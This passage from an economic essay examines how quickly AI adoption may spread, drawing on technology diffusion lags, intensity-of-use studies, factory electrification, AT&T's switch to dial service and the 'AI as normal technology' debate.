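| Electric cars | 1973 | 14 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 13 | 25 |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 | 16 |
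| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 13 | 6 |
| 2G networks | 1991 | 12 | 9 |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 10 | 7 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 10 | 3 |

The trend line is wrong by a factor of about three in both directions. Technologies that needed new physical infrastructure took much longer than the trend, and network technologies took less time. The trend implies a lag of 8 years for AI. The lag would be about 4 years if AI deviated from the line by the same proportion as the internet did, and about 21 years if it deviated by the same proportion as electric cars. The forecast therefore depends more on which technologies AI is compared with than on the trend.

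Generative AI probably belongs in the faster class, because it runs on phones and computers that people already own, and many services cost little or nothing. Electric cars, by contrast, needed charging points and a stronger grid. But the slow figures for electric cars and solar power are less reliable, because both count from prototypes.

Heavy equipment does not always slow adoption. Steelmakers began using oxygen furnaces around 1950, and the median adoption lag across the 35 countries with usable estimates is 14 years, compared with 18 on the trend line. A steelworks that already has its railway, power supply and customers can replace a furnace without waiting for others to build a network. Regulation can matter as much as equipment. According to WIPO, genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to approval. Once approved, modified cotton reached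 80 per cent of cotton land in roughly ten years in the United States and in five in South Africa. South Africa was faster partly because it had streamlined its approvals. An AI system that needs a regulator's permission could likewise wait a long time for approval and then spread quickly.

*Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger dataset, which allows a better test of which characteristics matter. It started with 5,990 national records of 130 technologies and kept the 1,750 records that a logistic curve fitted well. It measures speed by the steepness of each curve, which can be expressed as the number of years that use takes to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling. This measure begins after a technology has arrived.

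The median lag was 44 years for a technology first sold in 1743 and 7.2 years for one first sold in 2011. This is independent evidence of the acceleration, since Greene and colleagues used a different dataset and method and measured a different stage of diffusion. They also found that the spread around the trend widens for recent technologies, so the trend is least reliable for the ones most relevant to AI.

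In the data, small, cheap, standardised and simple technologies grew faster, as did those that need little material and those that people replace often. Technologies that individuals adopt grew faster than those that firms adopt. A consumer chatbot has nearly all of these advantages. Complex and customised technologies grew more slowly, as did those that replaced an existing technology. An AI system that a hospital connects to its patient records, or that a power company uses to balance its grid, has few of the advantages, because it is complex, specific to its site and often a replacement for something that already works.

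These relationships predict individual cases poorly. No combination of characteristics that Greene and colleagues tried explains more than 32 per cent of the variation in speed. Among technologies adopted mainly by firms, small size, low material use and short lifetimes no longer went with faster growth. The evidence that chatbot-like technologies spread fast therefore comes largely from consumer products and may not apply to companies and public institutions.

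Every dataset of this kind also has a selection problem, because inventions that stalled are mostly missing. WIPO chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries adopted widely, and fitting a logistic curve requires a technology that took off. This hardly matters for chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people already use, but it could matter a great deal for AI in a particular sensitive role, such as controlling a power station, because that use might never take off.

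### Forecasts that borrow past adoption paths

Some economists project AI adoption from the whole adoption path of an earlier technology rather than from its lag. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the OECD and Harvard, projects what share of firms will use AI in their core business by 2034. Its three scenarios follow past adoption paths, based mainly on American data. Ten years after each technology's "user-friendly breakthrough", adoption had reached 23 per cent for electricity (the slow scenario), 40 per cent for computers and the internet (medium), and 60 per cent for mobile phones (fast).

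Each country's projection starts from the estimated share of firms that used AI in their core business in 2024 and follows a logistic curve towards an assumed long-run ceiling of 80 per cent, at the speed at which the chosen technology spread. In the fast scenario, the United States starts at about 6 per cent and gains 57 percentage points in ten years, while Chile starts at about 1 per cent and gains 28 because it is at an earlier point on the same curve. In the slow scenario, the United States and other leading countries reach about 30 per cent.

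The scenarios involve the same choices that complicate measuring adoption lags. Counting from a user-friendly breakthrough leaves out the years before it, when electricity and computers spread most slowly. The mobile phone path counts individuals because the economists had no data on firms, so the fast scenario for companies is based on a consumer product. All three technologies used as models are also general-purpose technologies that succeeded.

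Adoption could also be faster than in the fast scenario. In that scenario, American adoption takes about 11 or 12 years to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling, while the newest technologies in Greene and colleagues' trend take 7.2 years. At the 7.2-year pace, with the same start and ceiling, about 78 per cent of American firms would be using AI in their core business by 2034. But Greene and colleagues' data include many consumer products, so firms may well be slower.

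Filippucci and colleagues prefer the medium scenario because they expect firms to need large investments in data, skills and new ways of working before they can use AI deeply. Yet adoption by businesses in the EU and the United States grew by about 50 per cent between 2024 and 2025, which matches the fast scenario. In the slow scenario, the share of American businesses using AI would have grown by about a fifth. One year of growth from a small base is weak evidence about the next nine years, but it is the only direct test so far, and it supports the fast scenario.

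The choice of path feeds straight into the economic results. Filippucci and colleagues calculate the productivity gain in a sector over ten years by multiplying three numbers:

gain = (gain on each task where workers use AI) × (share of tasks that AI can speed up) × (rise in adoption)

If AI gives a 30 per cent gain on each task it speeds up, and it can speed up half of all tasks in a sector, a 57-point rise in adoption gives the sector a gain of about 9 per cent, and a 24-point rise gives less than 4 per cent. An earlier paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), estimated that AI would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in a slow scenario and 0.8 to 1.3 in a fast one. Part of that difference comes from adoption and part from the assumption that AI can help with more tasks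 in the fast scenario.

*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) tests how well S-curves forecast the spread of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Each forecast starts partway along a technology's path and uses only the earlier data, fitted with an S-curve that need not be symmetrical. Once a technology had reached 5 per cent of its eventual level, the central forecasts were typically right to within a factor of two, even decades ahead.

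By the OECD measure, American firms had just passed that point in 2024. A forecast of 40 per cent that is accurate to within a factor of two covers 20 to 80 per cent, which includes all three OECD scenarios. The backtest also used technologies that had already finished growing, so it shows how accurate forecasts can be when a technology is certain to complete its curve, which nobody can know in advance. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns that careless use of S-curves turns contested processes into "stories of inevitability".

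### How recent AI forecasts have fared

Forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated how fast it would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd, who writes about AI, scored personal forecasts alongside those of AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

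Forecasters' largest errors were about what AI can do. Todd was more bullish than most and expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. But it had reached 94 per cent by September. Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

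Only one of the forecasts Todd reports is about how much people use AI at work. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Most also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Forecasters were badly wrong about capability, moderately wrong about use and right about the wider economy, at least over 18 months. Revenue is hard to classify because it depends on capability, price and use.

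For adoption, the relevant forecasting error is the one on work tasks, not the one on mathematics tests. On work tasks, use was about 1.4 times what most forecasters expected. That is close to the ratio between the OECD's fast and medium paths, which reach 60 and 40 per cent after ten years.

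## How intensively technologies are used after they arrive

A forecast of when AI will reach a country does not show how much people there will use it. Comin and Mestieri estimated both for older technologies and found that, over two centuries, poor countries have come much closer to rich ones in how soon they get a new technology but have fallen further behind in how much they use it.

### Telling a late start from light use

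Comin and Mestieri plot the amount of a technology in use, relative to GDP, on a logarithmic scale. The curves for different countries have much the same shape but different positions. A longer adoption lag moves a country's curve to the right, so the country reaches any given level later. The lag also affects how sharply the curve bends at a given date. The intensity of use moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

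A gap in technology use that comes from late adoption shrinks with time, while one that comes from less intensive use lasts until something else changes. In a made-up example that leaves out income and long-run trends, use of a machine grows in proportion to the years since a country adopted it. Country A adopts in 1950, country B adopts in 1970 and then follows the same path, and country C adopts in 1950 but always uses half as much as A. In 1980, B has had the machine for 10 years and A for 30, so B uses a third as much as A, which is less than C uses. B reaches 71 per cent of A's use by 2020 and 83 per cent by 2070, while C stays at 50 per cent.

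As in the earlier work, Comin and Mestieri estimate the lag from the bend of each curve. They measure how intensively a country uses a technology by the height of its curve, after accounting for income, common trends and the lag. They express this intensity as a percentage of the average for 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan.

The model treats the whole country as the adopter, so intensity rises both when more firms take up a technology and when each firm uses more of it. A low figure for tractors could mean that few farms own one, or that farms own one but could use three. Comin and Mestieri list possible causes of low intensity, such as taxes, lobbying by threatened industries, poor roads and scarce credit, but do not try to estimate how much each contributes.

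Comin and Mestieri convert the height of the curve into a measure of productivity, so an intensity of 50 per cent does not mean half as many tractors or phone calls. In their model, a small difference in productivity produces a large difference in use. With their average parameter values, a country whose intensity is 10 per cent lower produces about 38 per cent less with the technology, other things being equal.

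### Lags converged and intensity diverged

The data cover 25 technologies in 139 countries, from cotton spindles (1779) to the internet (1983). Of 1,841 country-technology pairs, 1,189 had lag estimates that passed the tests for plausibility and precision. Comin and Mestieri fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the lags and intensities, by year of invention. The table shows the values from those lines at three dates.

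| Invention year | Lag, Western countries (years) | Lag, other countries (years) | Intensity in other countries, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 | 79 | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 | 34 | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 | 14 | 24% |

The gap in arrival times shrank from 42 years to 3, while the relative intensity of use fell by more than half. The trend line for intensity explains only 11 per cent of the variation among non-Western countries, so it describes the average over many technologies but predicts any single one poorly.

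The basic model assumes that a country with twice the income wants twice as much of every technology. If demand for cars or telephones rises faster than income, a poor country would appear to use them lightly even if its people spent as anyone with their incomes would. When Comin and Mestieri let demand rise faster or slower than income, intensity in non-Western countries fell by 0.44 per cent for each year later that a technology was invented, compared with 0.50 per cent in the basic model. Six other variations gave rates between 0.37 and 0.89 per cent. The divergence therefore remains, though its speed is uncertain. A single drop around 1860 could also describe the pattern, but a steady decline fits the data better.

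In the earlier paper *Five Facts*, Comin and colleagues found that countries' use of a typical technology has converged at about 4 per cent a year. This is compatible with the finding above because late adopters catch up only part of the way with any one technology, as country B did, and the gap that remains has widened from one technology to the next.

Light use seems to have had large economic effects. When Comin and Mestieri fed their estimates into a growth model, differences in diffusion alone widened the income gap between Western and other countries by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, compared with an actual increase of 3.9. Adoption lags accounted for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and intensity of use accounted for the divergence in the twentieth. The simulation shows that the estimated differences are large enough to matter, but it doesn't explain why some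 countries used technologies so lightly.

### The 53 per cent figure

WIPO's 2026 study, which applies the same method, reports that developing economies use technologies about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies do. There are very large differences within this average. The table converts WIPO's estimates for nine technologies into percentages and gives the quantity on which each estimate is based.

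| Technology | What the data count | Intensity relative to advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Cars | 24% |
| Telephones | Main lines | 28% |
| Cellphones | Phones | 43% |
| Internet | Users | 44% |
| Electricity | Power generated | 46% |
| Personal computers | Computers | 50% |
| Wind power | Power generated | 99% |
| 3G networks | People within reach of a signal | 98% |
| 4G networks | People within reach of a signal | 135% |

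The 53 per cent is probably too high for developing economies, because it averages all 1,275 usable country-technology pairs, including 347 from advanced economies, whose average is 100 per cent by construction. The other 928 pairs average about 43 per cent, close to the 44 per cent that WIPO gives elsewhere in the same paper. Comin and Mestieri's headline figure of 47 per cent has the same problem, and it falls to about 36 per cent without the Western countries. The figures for cars and telephones in the table must also understate the real gaps.

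The rise from 47 to 53 per cent is also not good evidence that poor countries are catching up. WIPO's estimates average about 48 per cent for the 25 technologies that both studies cover, so nearly all of the rise comes from the six technologies that WIPO added. Individual estimates can also change a lot when the sample changes. The estimate for fertiliser went from 38 per cent, based on 92 countries, to 95 per cent, based on only 20.

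#### Why coverage is not use

The mobile figures measure coverage, the share of residents who live within reach of a mast, so two countries can both have 100 per cent coverage even if people in one use far more data. WIPO nevertheless reads the figures as evidence that developing countries skipped fixed telephone lines and went on to use mobile technology more intensively than rich ones.

The 4G figure of 135 per cent, which is 35 per cent above the advanced economies, probably reflects the model's adjustments for income and timing rather than heavier use. Economists designed those adjustments for quantities that can keep growing, such as tonnage and kilowatt-hours. 4G coverage cannot exceed the whole population, and it has largely levelled off as networks near that limit.

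Cellphones are a useful check, because the data for them count phones. The intensity for cellphones is 43 per cent, less than half the figure for the networks they connect to. WIPO's finding that the gap in intensity has begun to close for technologies invented after 1990 is based entirely on the three mobile networks. For technologies invented before 1990, intensity in developing economies was still about 0.29 per cent lower for each later year of invention.

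Wind power is better evidence of convergence because the data measure the electricity that turbines generate. But the estimate covers one technology in 32 countries, which is too little to establish that the old pattern has ended. WIPO also urges caution because newer technologies may be cheaper, more adaptable and easier to scale.

### Measuring the gap in years

Estimates of intensity depend on a model, whereas usage lags can be calculated from just two data series, one for the country and a long one for the United States. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) calculates them for ten technologies in 185 countries, based on the amount used per person.

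A technology's usage lag is calculated in the same way as an income lag, but with a measure such as computers or kilowatt-hours in place of income. The United States passed China's 2000 level of GDP per person in 1894, so China's income lag in 2000 was 106 years. In 1950 South Korea was 48 years behind the United States in electricity production per person, and in 2002 it was only 2 years behind in personal computers.

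In 1970, 32 of the 112 countries with data had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year Ford sold the first Model T. Countries more than 50 years behind in electricity produced too little to keep one 60-watt bulb per person lit all year, which takes about 526 kilowatt-hours. Lags in technology use were closely related to lags in income, and a country that was far behind in one technology was usually far behind in the others.

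A technology can reach a country early and still be little used there years later. WIPO estimates that the internet reached the average country only 6 years after 1983. Yet in 2002, 51 of 123 countries still had fewer internet users per person than the United States had in 1993, when web browsers appeared.

A usage lag cannot be longer than the American record of a technology's use, so the longest measurable lag in 2002 was 12 years for the internet and 21 for personal computers, compared with 68 for electricity in 1970. Poor countries appear less far behind in newer technologies, but Comin and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this is real or a result of the short records.

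A short lag can also mean a large difference in use. Hybrid corn use in Iowa rose from 12 to 88 per cent of its eventual level in about four years, so a region four years behind could have been using very little. Similarly, if AI use in the leading country is growing several-fold every year, a country two years behind may be using only a small fraction as much.

### How long technologies take to spread within the United States

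National averages leave out differences between regions. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2024), Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues tracked how new technologies spread among American cities by searching job advertisements for mentions of them.

They first looked for phrases that appeared in several patents filed between 1976 and 2014 but had not existed before 1970. They kept the phrases that Wikipedia pages mainly associated with a technology, which gave them 1,286 technologies, including smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning. They found 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of these technologies. To identify the technologies that mattered most to business, they counted mentions in earnings calls, where executives discuss company results with investors.

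For each technology and each of 917 urban areas, they divided the area's share of the technology's job advertisements by its share of all job advertisements. A value of 1 means the area has as many of these jobs as expected for its size. They measured how unevenly each technology's jobs were spread by dividing the standard deviation of these values by their mean (the coefficient of variation), which gives zero when every area has its proportionate share.

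Jobs in new technologies started out highly concentrated and spread slowly. Kalyani and colleagues followed each technology over time and found that their measure of concentration fell each year by 1.85 per cent of its starting value, which would bring it to zero after 54 years if the pace held. When they compared technologies of different ages, limited to those with at least 100 mentions in earnings calls, the estimate was 82 years. The first estimate is the better guide to how a technology spreads, because comparing old technologies with new ones mixes the effect of age with other differences between them.

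Both figures are extrapolations. The advertisements cover ten years, so Kalyani and colleagues could follow each technology for at most a decade, and their oldest technologies were about 30 years past their first surge in patents. By then, concentration had fallen by a little over a third. Perfect evenness is a demanding standard, since even college graduates are far from evenly spread among American cities. Half a century is therefore a rough estimate of when the jobs would be spread evenly, and a city could come to rely on a technology long before then.

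Job advertisements also don't measure use directly. A shop may depend on smartphones without mentioning them when it hires. Kalyani and colleagues point out that a technology can become so ordinary that employers stop naming it, which is why they left out older ones such as electricity. Their method works best while a technology is new, and it could miss the technologies people depend on most.

As a technology spreads, less skilled jobs move to new places faster than jobs that need a degree. The pioneering cities' advantage in jobs that need a degree would take about 45 years to disappear, compared with 31 years for less skilled jobs. Many of the jobs that spread involve using the technology, while research, development and production stay near where they began. A hospital or city council could therefore come to rely on a system even though most of the people who know how to build or repair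 it work far away.

### Why depth matters for dependence

For recent technologies, the arrival date is a poor guide to how intensively a country uses them. WIPO estimates that personal computers arrived with a lag of 11 to 17 years in the middle 80 per cent of countries. In the middle 80 per cent ranked by intensity of use, its estimates run from 19 to 106 per cent of the average for advanced economies, a more than fivefold difference. Arrival dates for steamships differed by well over a century, so they were a good indication of how far behind a country was.

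A society depends on a technology only if people use it intensively, at least in the places that matter, because an office that uses a tool only now and then would hardly notice losing it. How intensively a country uses a technology is a better indicator of dependence than when the technology arrived. But national intensity is an average, and one bank or power company could depend on a technology that the rest of the country barely uses.

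WIPO has not yet estimated how intensively generative AI is used. It expects that AI may follow 3G and 4G towards convergence between countries, since AI also relies on existing digital networks. The early evidence is mixed. People in India, Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines and Mexico use generative AI far more than would be expected from those countries' incomes, while poor internet access and a shortage of skills still hold back many low-income countries.

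The internet is a better precedent than 4G. It also spread over existing networks, and its data count people who used it. Developing economies got it quickly, but their estimated intensity of use was only 44 per cent of the advanced-economy level. If AI follows the same course, a country could get it early and still use it lightly for decades, and the richest countries will probably be the first to use it heavily enough to depend on it.

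## How long organisations take to rebuild work around a technology

Comin and Mestieri listed taxes, scarce credit and poor roads among the possible reasons why some countries use a technology lightly. Another reason is that organisations are slow to change how they work. A company can install a new machine within months but leave everything around it unchanged, from the layout of the building to the way it bills customers. It usually gets the most out of the machine only after rebuilding the work to suit it, which took decades in the best-documented cases. Rebuilding also makes it hard to go back. A telephone company that has dismissed its operators and replaced its customers' telephones cannot return to manual service in a week.

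### Electric motors in old factories

The best-known account of this delay is *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a short 1990 article by the economist Paul David. American companies had been buying computers for years without becoming noticeably more productive, and the economist Robert Solow had joked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David answered that the dynamo, or electric generator, had a similar history. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving American factory machinery in 1900, about two decades after Edison's first central power stations (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

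*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts all turned from morning until night, even when few machines were running. When a shaft or the engine broke, work stopped in a whole room or the whole factory.

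Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883. For years they used motors as a substitute for the steam engine and changed nothing else. A textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in the basement next to the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill's power now came from a dam upriver, but the factory floor looked the same as before.

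In the later 1890s, manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. They could remove the shafts altogether only with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that removing the shafts mattered more than saving energy. Factories no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them, and engineers could alter one department without stopping the others.

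Devine's figures imply that electric motors supplied about a quarter of one per cent of the power used to drive factory machinery in 1889. According to David and Wright, the share was just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. American manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades before the 1920s, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. By Devine's figures, factories produced 64 per cent more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 per cent fewer hours of work and 8 per cent more capital. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause, and David and Wright found that the productivity of capital rose along with electrification.

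The time factories needed to reorganise explains only part of the four decades between Edison's power stations and the boom of the 1920s. David put much of the delay down to money, since owners had no reason to scrap old plants that still worked. Electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914. When mass immigration from Europe ended, real industrial wages rose to between 50 and 70 per cent above their level of a decade earlier, which encouraged owners to save labour. A boom in investment then paid for new factories. A smaller part of the delay came from a lack of know-how, because somebody had to work out the new layouts industry by industry, which in David's words meant "building up a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers".

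American productivity picked up in the 1990s, and Pethokoukis credits David with foreseeing this. Before then, many offices had done much as the Taftville mill did, using personal computers largely as terminals for the mainframes they already owned.

### Why AT&T took ninety years to replace its operators

Factory owners had to wait for cheap power and for their old buildings to wear out. AT&T faced fewer outside obstacles. It was large and rich, made its own equipment, and dominated American telephone service for a century. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) study how the company automated a single task, connecting calls, which operators had done by plugging wires into a switchboard.

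Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. He offered it to the Bell System, AT&T's network, which did not reply, according to the Richmond Fed. Bell managers valued the flexibility of human operators and did not want customers to have to dial for themselves, and AT&T's own trials in the early 1900s produced no worthwhile savings. AT&T began to recommend automatic switching for large cities in 1917 and installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service covered 32 per cent of its network by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. AT&T converted its last manual exchange in 1978. *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* (Rinehart, 2024) dates the last manual switchboard in the whole country to 1991. That switchboard presumably belonged to a small independent company.

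Besides connecting calls, the operators timed them, wrote the tickets for billing, looked up numbers, and helped callers who had trouble getting through. The telephones, directories and prices were all designed for a system in which an operator answered. To do without operators, AT&T had to replace handsets, rewire exchanges, sometimes put up new buildings, print new directories, and use newspaper notices, film previews and demonstrations to teach the public to dial. It also needed a new numbering system. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, and a dial with ten digits could not transmit a name until someone thought of printing letters next to the digits. Regulators had to approve any change in prices, and Congress held hearings on the lost jobs.

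Feigenbaum and Gross also measured some of the reorganisation. They read more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date each city's switch to dial service, then used census records to compare telephone workers in cities that had and had not switched. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the switch cut the number of operators by nearly half and total telephone employment by 30 per cent. The numbers of clerks and mechanics grew, because clerks took over the operators' other duties and mechanics looked after the machines.

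#### Why replacing one task can lose money

Feigenbaum and Gross explain the company's reluctance with a small model. A business consists of several activities, such as billing or handling complaints. Each combines a task of its own with one task that all of them share, which at AT&T was connecting the call. The cost of an activity is:

cost = 1 − (α/2) × (number of its two tasks done by machine) − β (only if both tasks use the same method)

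Here α is the saving from automating both tasks and β is the saving from having them match. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, the activity costs 0.85 when people do both tasks, 0.90 when the company automates only the shared task, and 0.65 when it automates both. Automating only the shared task would therefore lose money even if the switch were free. Automating both would save a lot, provided that the company can afford to convert every activity at once.

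The model is highly simplified and its values are illustrative, but it shows why an organisation can sensibly ignore a good machine for years and then replace a whole system.

#### What the ninety years consist of

Reorganisation explains only part of AT&T's delay. The switch was not good enough for much of the first thirty years, and for much of the last forty the places still without it were too small for it to pay. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. A city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible pairs, and a town with a tenth as many subscribers stood to save only about a hundredth as much. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7 per cent of the places outside the largest 500. Between 1919 and 1940, when the technology worked and the big cities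 needed it, AT&T converted 60 per cent of its network. Two decades is therefore a better estimate than nine decades of how long a capable company took to make such a change, although AT&T had spent part of the earlier period learning how to do it.

State-run telephone services elsewhere automated no faster than AT&T, whose status as a regulated monopoly might have slowed it. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia's changeover ran from 1912 to 1991.

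Not every technology needs this kind of change. Vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century because doctors could use them without changing much else, and farmers had to change little besides their seed to grow hybrid corn. Feigenbaum and Gross use a distinction from the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb between "point solutions", which fit into existing work, and "system solutions", which need a new system around them. Software that flags suspicious card payments is a point solution, while a shop that predicts what customers want and posts it before they order would need a system solution.

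Public bodies also have to reorganise work around new technology. When the US Internal Revenue Service moved tax returns onto computers in the 1960s, it had to introduce a new identification system for taxpayers, move work from branch offices to central ones, and review how the whole agency functioned.

### The "normal technology" thesis

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which they regard as transformative. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

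Narayanan and Kapoor separate several stages that people often group together as "AI progress". Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn those methods into products. Other organisations then decide whether to adopt the products, and use spreads through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so a jump in what models can do does not bring an equal jump in what hospitals or factories do with them. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, though they present this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

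AI researchers seem to expect a long delay too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap includes the time the economy would need to put the machines to work. But the survey a year earlier had given 2060 and 2164, and the wording of a question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. The answers also predate most of the recent progress in AI. They are good evidence that researchers distinguish capability from use, but they don't reliably show how many years separate the two.

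Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the thesis in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* when they announced a new research organisation in November 2026. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still believe the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability.

The restatement gives no number of years for this claim and focuses more on changing the bottlenecks. In medicine, for example, Kapoor and colleagues note that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years. They ask whether regulators and drug companies could make the trials themselves faster, for instance by doing more of the testing in computer simulations. This position is more useful than a flat prediction of decades, but it is a weaker basis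 for a forecast. If people can shorten the bottlenecks, we can no longer use the time factories took to electrify to predict how long hospitals will take to reorganise around AI.

### Could AI do the rebuilding?

AI can do some of the work of reorganising around it, whereas a dynamo could not redesign a factory and a telephone switch could not print a directory. An AI agent, a program that carries out a long task with little supervision, can rewrite the old software that a new system has to connect to. It can also interview staff about how a process works and record their answers, draft new procedures, and train the people who will follow them. In David's account, a shortage of experienced architects held up the redesign of factories, but a company can run as many copies of an agent as it can pay for.

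The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) makes the more general claim behind this argument in *AI is not a normal technology*. Theahura has yet to hear a reason why AI could not do any given thing a person can, "including manage other AIs", and says any remaining gap could be closed by paying enough people to record themselves doing the work and training the next model on the recordings. If this is right, AI can also learn to reorganise a company.

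In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, AI that does its own integration would lower the cost of converting each task. Where the tasks have to match, a company would still automate them together rather than one at a time, but doing so would pay off sooner. This would also be true for smaller organisations, like AT&T's small towns. Use could then stay low for years and rise suddenly, so low use today would be weak evidence that change will be slow.

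The argument holds only if agents can do the work, organisations let them do it, and the steps left for people are short.

#### Whether agents can do the work

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with a checkable answer and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they asked leading agents to conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers outright. Rebuilding an organisation involves both kinds of task. An agent that rewrites a payroll program can check whether the new version produces the same payslips as the old one, but a hospital has no such check when deciding whether nurses as well as doctors should act on a system's warnings.

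Forecasters have often underestimated AI's capabilities, so its failures at open-ended work today are weak evidence that it will still fail in three years. Lack of ability is probably the obstacle to adoption that will shrink fastest.

#### Whether organisations will let them

An AI agent can rebuild how a company works only if someone gives it access to the company's records and the authority to change its systems. AT&T's headquarters recommended automatic switching in 1917, but its regional companies made the decisions. More engineers would not have settled their managers' doubts about whether the machines were reliable or would save money, or stopped some customers from being upset at having to dial their own calls.

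People can also keep opposing a technology after it has been shown to work. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

Competition pushes organisations to rebuild faster. Many of the productivity gains from electrification in the 1920s came from new factories, which had no old drive shafts to remove. Similarly, a new company today can organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. Start-ups can't take over a court or a city's water supply in this way, which is one reason to expect the most safety-critical uses of AI to come last.

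#### Whether the remaining human steps are short

Suppose people must still spend a share h of the time that a reorganisation used to take, and agents do the rest s times faster. If the steps follow one another, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

A hypothetical reorganisation would once have taken ten years, including four for approvals, negotiations with staff, building work and getting used to the new system. If AI agents do the other six years' work a hundred times faster, the project takes about four years, a speed-up of about 2.5. Making the agents ten times faster again would save only about three more weeks, while halving the time taken by the human steps would save two years.

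AI could therefore shorten a reorganisation a great deal and still leave it slow. How much time it saves depends on h, and nobody has a good estimate of h for AI in ordinary organisations. It surely varies. AT&T would have had a large h, because it had to change millions of telephones and win over regulators, while a company that only wants its old reports in a new format might have an h near zero. Agents can also shorten some human steps, for example by preparing an application that a regulator can read faster, but they cannot make the regulator's decision unless the law changes.

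### AI companies and everyone else

The clearest evidence that reorganising work need not take two decades comes from AI companies. In a securities filing of October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct the work and review the results instead of writing code line by line. Anthropic thus reorganised one of its central activities in about two years.

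A 45-fold rise in code does not imply a 45-fold rise in useful software, but it suggests how far the reorganisation has gone. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading new code in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. So engineers must now read much of the new code less closely, or leave much of the checking to automated tests and other AI systems.

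Elsewhere the change has been much smaller. Todd's figure for work tasks and Filippucci and colleagues' figure for American firms' core business were both around 6 per cent. These averages combine companies that had not bought AI with companies that had bought it and carried on much as before, so they cannot show how common the second group is. Rinehart notes that in some surveys more than 80 per cent of AI and automation projects fail, and attributes this to the connections between tasks inside a company. That was in early 2024, before agents could do much of the integration work, so those failures are weak evidence of whether agents can remove the obstacle.

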